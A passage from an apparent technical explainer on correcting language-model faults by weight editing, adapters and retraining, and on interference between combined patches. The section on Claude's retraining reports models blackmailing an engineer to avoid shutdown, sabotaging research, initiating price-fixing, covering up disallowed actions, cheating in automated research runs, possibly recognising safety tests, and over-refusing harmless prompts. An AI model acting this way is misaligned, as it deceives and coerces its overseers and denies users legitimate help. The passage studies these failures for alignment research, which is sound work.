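- *Reliability* is the share of edited prompts that get the new answer.
- *Generalisation* is the share of paraphrases that get it.
- *Locality* is the share of unrelated prompts that get the same answer as before.

Meng and colleagues inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and used slightly different measures. The first two columns below show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

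| Method | Edit works | Carries over to paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

All three methods pass the first test, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads the new answer to other subjects, while limiting how much the weights change mostly teaches the model the exact wording. ROME does well on all three tests.

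The choice of unrelated prompts strongly affects whether a test detects damage from an edit. When Meng and colleagues used facts picked at random, every method scored about the same as the unedited model, because damage is most likely among similar subjects. A developer who edits a fact about one painkiller in the health assistant should therefore test facts about other painkillers before facts about capital cities.

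A model can pass the three tests without fully absorbing the fact. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers about Seattle's landmarks. Ren and colleagues add a fourth test, *portability*, for whether the model can reason from the new fact. In their experiments, retrieving the new information and giving it to the model as text worked better than every method that edited the weights.

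Ren and colleagues also offer an explanation of how a small edit can do wide damage. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A change of 0.1 is only 1 percent of the usual signal in a direction where activations typically measure 10, but ten times the usual signal where they measure 0.01. The researchers don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning, so they identify a vulnerability but don't establish how much harm a given edit will do.

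Edits suit a missing or wrong fact better than a bad habit. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests edits on moral judgements, using the phrase that describes an action as the key. But a reluctance to give unwelcome news has no single phrase as its key, because it can appear in answers about medicine, money or schoolwork. Even where the health assistant lacks facts about a few drugs, the results on retrieval suggest that a reference table would work better than an edit.

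### Removing the patch

A separate adapter or learned prefix is easy to remove, because the original weights are still there and the developer only has to stop loading it. Han and Takahashi package their patch as an adapter partly for this reason.

Merging an adapter means calculating W + BA once and storing the result in place of W. The model then runs as fast as it did without the patch, but the original weights are overwritten. To restore them, the developer has to subtract BA, which requires a stored copy of the adapter, or load a saved copy of the original model. A direct edit overwrites weights as soon as it is made, so undoing it also requires a record of the change or a saved copy of the model. A developer who has lost the record may still be able to find the edit, since *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the simple structure of a ROME edit can reveal which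 layer it changed. Keeping a copy is much easier, and Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapters for GPT-3 would add only about 1 percent to the storage for the model itself.

Subtraction also has to happen before any further training. If a customer fine-tunes a model that contains a merged safety patch, the new training adjusts the weights to work with the patch in place. Subtracting the patch afterwards produces a new, untested model rather than the earlier one. Merging several adapters or making a long series of edits also complicates removal, because the changes can interfere with one another.

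## Correcting behaviour by retraining

Adapters and weight edits change a small, known part of a model. Retraining can change every weight, so it is more likely to correct a general tendency, such as the health assistant's reluctance to give unwelcome news. How broadly a correction applies depends on when in training the developer makes it, and at least as much on the data.

### Four levels of retraining

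The smallest form of retraining is narrow fine-tuning, which borders on patching. The next step up is a new post-training run with different examples or rewards. A developer can add a stage before post-training in which the model trains on documents about how it should behave. The most drastic option is to start again with a new pretraining run on different text.

Ettinger and colleagues report that a model with 32 billion weights took 47 days to pretrain and 9 days to post-train. If all 1,024 chips ran throughout, pretraining used about 1.16 million chip-hours and post-training about 221,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, pretraining cost about $2.3 million and post-training about $440,000. Frontier models are much larger, and their developers rarely publish such figures.

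| Level | What it can reach | Cost and delay | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning | Behaviour in situations like the examples, and sometimes well beyond them | Hours to days; a dollar or two of computing for a very small model | The target, similar harmless requests, general abilities, and unrelated subjects to which the change may have spread |
| New post-training | Habits across many tasks, including those that a faulty reward caused | About 9 days and $440,000 for 32 billion weights; often weeks | Everything the developer tests before a release, and every patch that reads or changes activations |
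| Documents before post-training | What the model expects an AI like itself to do | Little extra training, but post-training has to follow | The same, plus whether the model acts on the documents or merely recites them |
| New pretraining | Knowledge and expectations that came from the original text | About 47 days and $2.3 million for 32 billion weights, then post-training; months at the frontier | Everything, since the result is a different model |

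### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic corrected a fault by retraining. The fault appeared in the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. In fictional test scenarios, these models sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers call such tests *honeypots* because they offer the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

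The team considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve other abilities. Or the safety training might have left a gap, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the honeypot tests the model acted on its own, using tools such as email. Anthropic now thinks this gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. The model seems to have treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

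The choice of fix depends on the cause, because better data can fill a gap in training but would have to compete with any other part of training that was producing the misbehaviour. Later experiments supported the gap explanation, because misbehaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning, even in the model that had received no special treatment.

### Training on the test, or on advice

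The team first trained Sonnet 4 on situations very like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI turned the opportunity down. They then tested Sonnet 4 in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Although every training example showed the right decision, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

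Training on answers with better reasoning made much more difference, and the best set of these answers cut misbehaviour to about 3 percent. The researchers generated the answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these answers made the same decision as before, but it more often discussed its ethical obligations instead of ignoring the opportunity to misbehave.

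They also tried examples that looked very different from the test. In these, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Claude gives a careful answer in line with its constitution. It uses no tools and does not face the dilemma itself.

| What Sonnet 4 trained on | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
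| Nothing further | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right decision | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with better reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice therefore worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text resembling the test. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training, so the subject matter of the advice doesn't explain its success.

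Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn ethical reasoning as well as correct conclusions from the good answers. That would make sense, since a model could learn many lessons from a bare refusal, including "don't do this in stories about office email", and giving reasons rules out some of the narrower ones. However, they describe much of their work as empirical observation and don't claim to fully understand why their methods work.

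The more important difference showed up in Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour besides those in the honeypots. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. The researchers consider training on such dilemmas risky because it improves the test result but leaves most of the problem in place, so the developer loses a warning sign without making the model much safer.

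Something similar seems to have happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those dilemmas. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

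Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on some narrow faults, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak. They object to doing so for the blackmail because they regard it as a symptom of a much broader failure. By the same reasoning, developers could train a health assistant that lacks facts about certain drugs on questions about those drugs. If the assistant avoids giving unwelcome news in general, it might learn more from advising users on how to tell a friend that a business plan won't work.

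### Documents and stories

Besides training on advice given in chats, Anthropic tried to change what the model believes about AIs before it learns to be an assistant, using *synthetic document fine-tuning*. Another model writes text that resembles pretraining material, such as documents discussing Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The pretrained model trains on this text, then on a small amount of ordinary chat data.

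Training on a large set of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, so the effect carried over to situations that the training text didn't cover. These rates can't be compared directly with the figures for the advice, because they cover only blackmail and come from experimental models with much less post-training than Sonnet 4.

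One set of about 12,000 stories portrayed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether this theme mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

The models also recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more when the team trained them on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers. This may be because models learn most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining, while chats mainly teach them how an assistant behaves. A chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts about itself might therefore teach the model to invent such facts.

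Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of their constitution also tended to blackmail less, which is evidence that they had not merely learned to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. The gap is a defect in coherence, because a developer's description of a character called Claude fits the system only insofar as the system consistently behaves as that character.

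Training on documents can also improve test scores for the wrong reason. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) describes training on documents that explain how safety tests are typically structured but don't describe good behaviour. One model's rate of harmful actions on a blackmail-type test fell from 56.3 to 3.2 percent. The model may have become more cautious in general, or it may have learned to recognise tests, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Anthropic's documents were about character instead of tests, so test recognition is a less likely explanation there, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely on honeypots alone.

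### Documents as a guide to later training

*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) makes this kind of reading a separate stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A *model spec* is a document describing how a model should behave, like Claude's constitution. In the open model Qwen3-32B, the extra stage followed by fine-tuning reduced blackmail-type misbehaviour from 54 to 7 percent. Fine-tuning the model to reason from a written policy, without the extra stage, reduced it only to 14 percent.

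The same work may also help explain why alignment training generalises well in some cases and badly in others. Models trained on different specs and then fine-tuned on identical examples generalised differently, each in line with its own spec. Suppose the health assistant trains on 500 examples of warnings about medicines. These might also make it franker about money if earlier documents explained that it warns people because they need the truth to make good decisions, but might make it evasive if those documents explained that it does so to protect the company from lawsuits.

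Developers can also add documents to pretraining itself, an approach known as *alignment pretraining*. In experiments, synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1 percent of the text, and misaligned actions fell from 45 to 9 percent. This is encouraging for developers who are about to pretrain a model anyway, but it would rarely justify a new pretraining run to fix one fault, because training on documents afterwards costs much less.

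### Whether the gains survive reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes late in post-training and can change a model a great deal, so it might undo an earlier correction. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic chat and tool-use training, while the other three were also trained on constitutional documents, followed by different kinds of examples. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The advantage from the documents and the good examples persisted throughout, and the model trained on both still ended up better than the generic one.

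This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour as the earlier training. A harder test would reward the model for finishing programming tasks that it can finish by cheating. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat when its training encourages it. Anthropic has, however, used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail-type tests after its full training. That is more realistic evidence, but Anthropic changed other parts of the training at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from these methods.

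Variety in the reinforcement learning tasks also helped. The team took chat tasks containing harmful requests and added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Mixing in these tasks made the model's behaviour in the honeypots improve noticeably faster, which suggests that it had originally misbehaved partly because it had rarely seen safe behaviour in a setting that mentioned tools.

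### Letting AI agents look for the fix

Kutasov and colleagues went through many versions of their data sets, and such trial and error takes researchers a lot of time. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to AI agents. Their August 2026 study covers ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, hallucination and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a model with 2 to 7 billion weights, and used the score to plan their next attempt. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in fees, so five agents cost at most about $960 for the full 48 hours, plus the cost of the chips.

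Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. They combined the scores for each failure using the geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark doesn't improve. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent. A method that closes 100 percent of the first gap and none of the second scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 50 percent.

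According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the safety gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, in simulated conversations with an auditing program called Petri. For the seven failures on which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best.

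The variety of benchmarks was probably essential. When agents working on jailbreaks could optimise only one benchmark, the winning method did not carry over to the others, and in the worst case the model over-refused so severely that it answered only 6 percent of harmless prompts. Anthropic's honeypots were also a narrow target, and they too led to a fix that did not carry over to other cases.

In most of the proposed methods, the model learns partly from its own outputs. For sycophancy, a typical method trains the model to answer a question the same way when the user has stated a mistaken belief as it does when the user has not. The most successful version first steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then used the copy as the teacher. A steering vector can therefore be useful for producing training data even if it would be a poor permanent patch.

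### Ten failures at once

The main experiments fixed the ten failures separately, on five small models, and never combined the ten fixes in one model. They therefore don't show whether a fix for sycophancy would undo a fix for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues examined a related question by having agents look for single methods that reduce ten failures at once. The list of failures was partly different and included self-harm, harassment and emotional reliance. They used two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, and let 12 agents work on each for a week.

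The score for these runs is the geometric mean of the percentage of the gap closed on the failures that improved, multiplied by the fraction of failures that improved. A method that closes 20 percent of the gap on all ten failures scores 20, as does one that closes 40 percent on five and none on the other five.

The ten aims were largely compatible. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of the 340 methods tested improved all ten, as did 141 of the 227 tested on the larger model. Some methods made the models more likely to help with harmful requests, but these setbacks were small, and only two methods across both runs were flagged for a significant decline in any of the ten aims.

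Safety and helpfulness conflicted much more sharply. The highest-scoring method on the smaller model scored 48 but was rejected because it made the model refuse too much. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. On sycophancy, for example, the rejected method closed 64.5 percent of the gap and the accepted one 16.7 percent. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. On the larger model, the four highest-scoring methods also damaged its arithmetic.

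The limit on over-refusal was strict, at 1.02 on a judge's scale from 1 to 10. The rejected method averaged only 1.87, which some developers might accept for such a large gain in safety. However, the ratings came from the same adversarial conversations that were used to measure safety, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would refuse ordinary users' requests.

Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had gone through some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten failures at once and could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 percent in the released Opus 4.8.

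Anthropic describes the small data set as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that figure probably overstates the difference. Sonnet 5 chose its solution using the same audit that produced the 65 percent, while production training also has to deal with problems outside those ten categories. Still, the result suggests that a new round of alignment training may need far less data than developers usually use, which would make retraining a more realistic alternative to patching.

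Fixes that take few resources are less useful if nobody can tell whether they work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the AI agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, because much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to check. Chen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing failures that already had benchmarks. They still found attempts at cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by agents that trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

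### Forgetting

A model trained on new material can lose abilities that the material doesn't exercise. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, although the loss is often mild. The agents' methods had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

Even among the measured abilities, scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check missed these losses because it rejected a method only if the uncertainty ranges before and after training didn't overlap. With 200 prompts and a score near 70 percent, each range extends about 6 points either way, so a loss of up to about 12 points can pass.

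The ten drops are statistically convincing together, though no single one is. If the training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The true chance is higher because the runs weren't fully independent, since they used the same prompts and some used the same model. Still, a real loss seems much more likely than bad luck. A company would notice such a loss if its health assistant started ignoring instructions about how to format a dosage table.

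Developers have ways to limit forgetting, and 63 percent of the agents' methods included one. Some mixed ordinary instruction data back into the training. Others penalised the new model for departing from the old one, typically with a quantity called the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and the p's are the probabilities that the two models give each token. Suppose the old model gives "yes" and "no" 50 percent each. If the new model gives them 60 and 40 percent, the penalty is about 0.02. If it gives them 90 and 10 percent, the shift is four times as large, but the penalty is about 18 times as large, at 0.37. Training can therefore make small adjustments with little penalty, but large ones must bring enough benefit to outweigh a much larger penalty. The penalty applies only to text that appears in training, so it gives weaker protection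 to abilities that this text doesn't use.

### Spread, poor generalisation and delay

Unwanted habits can spread during training, as the goblins did, but so can good behaviour. In one OpenAI experiment, researchers replaced 5 percent of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with data that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. Scores improved on 44 of 53 alignment tests that were not used in training. When the added data covered only health, scores still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, which suggests that medical examples might reduce the health assistant's general reluctance. But the broader training also raised refusals of harmless chat requests from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, an off-target effect that a developer would have to look for.

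Corrections can also fail to spread. Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, published seven months earlier, in which Kutasov and colleagues also found that most obvious approaches generalised badly and had to search for ones that did better. But Lindsey's assessment suggests that their success was not easy to repeat across the whole of Claude's character.

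If Anthropic's newer training taught Claude why some actions are wrong, it evidently didn't always stop Claude from taking them. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have recently directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Claude Fable 5, released a month after *Teaching Claude Why*, initiated price-fixing in a simulation while describing it as unethical.

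Even a successful correction takes time to reach users, which is why OpenAI had to patch GPT-5.5 with an instruction about goblins. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, but the first model to benefit from the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* was Opus 4.5, six months later. In between, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it had trained on dilemmas resembling the test.

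## What happens when patches are combined

A retrained model can take months to arrive, so a developer may have to patch several faults in the meantime, and those patches have to work together. The health assistant might have an instruction about unwelcome news, an adapter that restores its refusals, and edits to a few facts about drugs. Each patch could pass its own tests, and the assistant could still get worse once all of them are in place.

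### Measuring interference

Interference is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. For two patches, A and B, and any score Y:

I = Y(both) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither)

Suppose the assistant scores 70 on a test of medical advice without patches, 69 with A, 68 with B and 60 with both. A alone lowers the score by 1 point and B alone by 2, so one would expect 67 with both. The actual score is 7 points lower, which matches the formula: 60 − 69 − 68 + 70 = −7. A developer who tests each patch only on the unpatched model will not see this loss.

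Small amounts of interference are hard to detect because the formula combines four scores, each with its own sampling error. If those errors are independent and equal, the margin of error for I is twice the margin for one score. With scores accurate to within 3 points, I is accurate to within 6, so a result of −7 is only just convincing.

A negative result can also occur without harm. If A and B each raise the score from 70 to 80 by correcting the same mistakes, and the score with both is also 80, then I is −10. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five changes to the design and training of small language models, distinguishes this case, where two changes provide the same benefit, from the case where one alters how well the other works. The formula can't distinguish them, so a developer should look at all four scores as well as I.

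*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to three demands in a prompt: answer format, persona and urgency. It subtracts the baseline and the three separate effects from the actual result. The remainder includes any interference between pairs, so it can't show whether a failure needs all three demands or only two. That requires testing the pairs as well, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added demand.

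### Why separate effects don't add up

Patches can interfere with each other because a model multiplies activations together as well as adding them, for example in attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) works through a simple case in which a network multiplies two internal values. If both values are 3, the output is 9. A patch that adds 1 to one value gives 4 × 3 = 12, and a patch that adds 2 to the other gives 3 × 5 = 15. Adding the separate effects of these patches, 3 and 6, to the original output would give 18, but applying both patches gives 4 × 5 = 20. The extra 2 is the product of the two changes.

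Thresholds inside the network have a similar effect. Two patches that each push a unit too weakly to activate it may activate it together, and then produce a behaviour that neither produces alone.

A developer can allow for this by installing the stronger patch first and then recalculating the other on the patched model. This makes the second patch more accurate, but the developer can no longer remove the first without recalculating the second. This dependence is a small version of the correction cascade that Sculley and colleagues described.

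### Two cases from ordinary use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, each change "had looked beneficial individually", but together they may have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no scores for the separate changes, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much they interfered with each other. Still, the update was made through training, which suggests developers can't avoid interference just by training every correction into the weights.

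A patch caused a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

The ability to remove patches one at a time is an advantage only once the developer knows which one to remove. Anthropic could easily remove the line, but it had trouble working out what had gone wrong. It had begun investigating complaints in early March, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Other changes had affected different groups of users at different times, so the overall result looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

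### Editing, unlearning and compression

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, carried out an early systematic study of combined changes. They tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change:

- *Editing* replaced facts in the model, through fine-tuning, LoRA or MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once.
- *Unlearning* trained the model to lose hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity.
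- *Compression* made the model cheaper to run, either by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation).

Compression isn't a patch, because it doesn't correct a misbehaviour. But developers compress nearly every model they deploy, so a patch is of little use if compression undoes it.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and ten batches of 50 edits. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied each pair of changes in both orders and calculated two measures. *Order-free error* is how far the better order's result falls short of perfect. *Order sensitivity* is the difference between the results of the two orders. If 95 percent of edits work in one order and 71 percent in the other, order-free error is 0.05 and order sensitivity is 0.24.

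The second measure gives clearer evidence of interference, because a difference in results between the two orders can't come from either change alone. A high order-free error may only mean that one of the methods works badly on its own. The table converts some of the published figures back into success rates for the edits.

| Editing method | Combined with | Success in the better order | Success in the worse order |
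|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Unlearning by RMU, which disturbs activations on hazardous subjects | 100% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning | Unlearning by gradient difference, which makes hazardous answers less likely | 99% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ quantisation, from 16 bits per weight to 4 | 99% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ quantisation, from 16 bits per weight to 4 | 79% | 43% |
| MEMIT | Wanda pruning, which removes a quarter of the weights | 95% | 71% |

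No single order was always best, so a developer who combines such changes has to choose the order to suit the methods. Edits worked better when made before GPTQ but after AWQ, although both are quantization methods. Pruning usually did less harm when it came before the edits, but unlearning generally worked better before compression than after it.

Much of this interference did not show up in MMLU scores. Changing the order in which MEMIT and Wanda were applied changed the success of the edits by 24 points but made no measurable difference to the MMLU score. General tests are as poor at detecting interference as they are at detecting the over-refusal that *PatchBench* measured.

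In the most encouraging result, editing and RMU unlearning hardly affected each other. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the edited facts had nothing to do with the hazardous subjects. Two patches to the health assistant's answers about drugs would be a harder test.

Later work examines why order matters. Suppose one round of training moves a weight halfway to 8, and another moves it halfway to 0. Starting from 4, this order gives 6 and then 3, while the reverse gives 2 and then 5. The two final values average 4, and the order determines whether the weight ends 1 below or 1 above that average. *Commutator Memory* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. With the training content held fixed, it reports that two updates leave a component in the weights that depends on their order, and that swapping the updates reverses its sign. The paper also tries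 to identify the individual tokens where the order changes the model's predictions, which would be far more useful to a developer than a small drop in an average score.

### Merging adapters

Developers can combine patches by training adapters separately and adding all their changes to the same weights. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public adapters, for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. They measured the effect on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval).

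| How the four adapters were merged | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Adding every change in full | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Task Arithmetic: halving every change, then adding | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES: dropping small changes and resolving conflicts of sign | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| MagMax: keeping only the largest change to each weight | 68.5% | 52.4% |
| DARE: dropping changes at random and enlarging the rest | 62.2% | 45.7% |

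Simply adding the four adapters together did a lot of damage, especially to programming, even though one of them was a programming adapter. Halving the changes avoided all the measurable loss in mathematics and nearly two thirds of the loss in programming.

Interference doesn't explain all of these losses, because some of the adapters lowered scores on their own. Aharon and colleagues tested six pairings of one adapter with one benchmark, and the adapter lowered the score in three and clearly raised it in only one. No adapter clearly helped with GSM8K, so a merging rule could do well on that test just by weakening all four. That would be a poor way to combine patches, because halving a safety adapter might also halve its effect on safety. A developer who uses such a rule needs to check that each patch still corrects the fault it targets.

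Damage from faulty adapters can also be mistaken for interference. One adapter that Aharon and colleagues considered had been trained on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. In a controlled comparison, including the defective adapters increased the loss on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 points, and the Llama 3 adapter caused nearly all of the increase. Such mistakes are common. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, only 7.5 percent passed a check that they matched their declared model and changed it by more than a trivial amount. A company that makes its own patches should have fewer mismatches, but it can easily create one by updating the model and keeping the old adapters.

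### Bringing back a suppressed behaviour

Merging adapters could undo an earlier correction. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B, one on medical text and one on examples of following instructions. The prompt told the model to give only its final answer. As the medical adapter's share of the merged change increased, the model began to write out its reasoning again.

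Zou reports that this leakage was 3 to 15 times higher than with the instruction adapter alone, across eight families of models. That range is weak evidence about merging because it was measured with the medical adapter at a weight of 1 and the instruction adapter at 0, so it compares two single adapters. At intermediate weights, raising one adapter's weight lowers the other's, so some leakage probably results simply from weakening the adapter that suppressed it. Zou also acknowledges that the medical data may contain written-out reasoning, which the model could have learned to copy.

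There is better evidence that the behaviour depends on something specific inside the model. When Zou removed one direction from the scores a reasoning model gives to possible next tokens, its failures to follow the strict prompt fell from over 80 percent to under 35 percent. This fits the idea that the instruction adapter had suppressed the habit without erasing it, though it doesn't show that merging caused the failures. GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins also remained in its weights while an instruction kept them out of its answers. If a patch works this way, anything that weakens it could bring the fault back, including the halving that protected the GSM8K scores.

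### Keeping adapters separate

A common proposal for preventing interference is to make the adapters' changes orthogonal, so that neither adds anything along the other's direction. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, enforced this exactly in the image generator SDXL. They trained 30 adapters, each for one object or animal, and merged them in pairs. For each pair, they randomly divided a layer's output values between the two adapters, so that they never changed the same value.

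This didn't keep the concepts any more distinct. Viewers preferred the images from plain addition 81 percent of the time, partly because dropping values made the images worse. In a fairer comparison, against a control that dropped values at random without keeping the adapters apart, viewers chose the orthogonal version 53 percent of the time, close to an even split. Language models may behave differently, but the earlier examples of steering would lead us to expect this result, because changes at right angles in one layer can still interact in the next.

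*New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser kind of separation. In its method, READ, a new adapter can respond to patterns that earlier adapters detect, but it can't alter how those adapters turn patterns into output. The developer freezes the old adapters and trains only a small set of connections for the new one. Over 32 sequences of added skills, READ beat the best of 14 other merging methods 24 times, with an average score of 0.774 against 0.702. All eight losses were on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

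Adding an adapter with READ involves another round of training on data from all the earlier tasks, so the developer has to keep the training data for every patch. READ also protects the old adapters only within each layer, because later layers still receive the combined output of the old and new adapters.

A developer can choose which adapters to combine for each request instead of merging them permanently. In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) attach up to 260 adapters, measure how strongly each responds to the request, and combine the 20 with the strongest responses. This needs no extra training and sometimes beats methods that require it, by up to 3.6 percent, though on BBH with Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than a simple average of relevant adapters. When the adapters are patches, this method shares a weakness with routers. A safety adapter might respond strongly to one wording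 of a question but miss the top 20 on another, which would make the assistant less consistent even if its average score improved.

### Why a long series of edits fails

Edits to individual facts are much smaller than adapters, so a model can absorb more of them, but there is still a limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. For about ten rounds, the edits worked and the model's general language ability held steady. Both then deteriorated rapidly and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. A developer who stopped testing after 500 edits would have had no reason to expect the collapse.

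Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse by breaking each weight matrix into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of a matrix detects one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output, and its strength is called a *singular value*. When the researchers rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest parts, which made up the top 5 percent of total strength, the model kept about 63 percent of its performance. Random changes to the strongest parts did far more damage than equally large changes to the weakest ones. As the edits accumulated, the directions of the strongest parts slowly rotated, and by round 20 they were almost at right angles to where they had started.

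This is good evidence that such damage can cause a collapse, but the timing doesn't match exactly. Performance fell quickly after round 10, while the researchers' overall measure of drift dropped sharply only after about round 15, so it would be a poor early warning.

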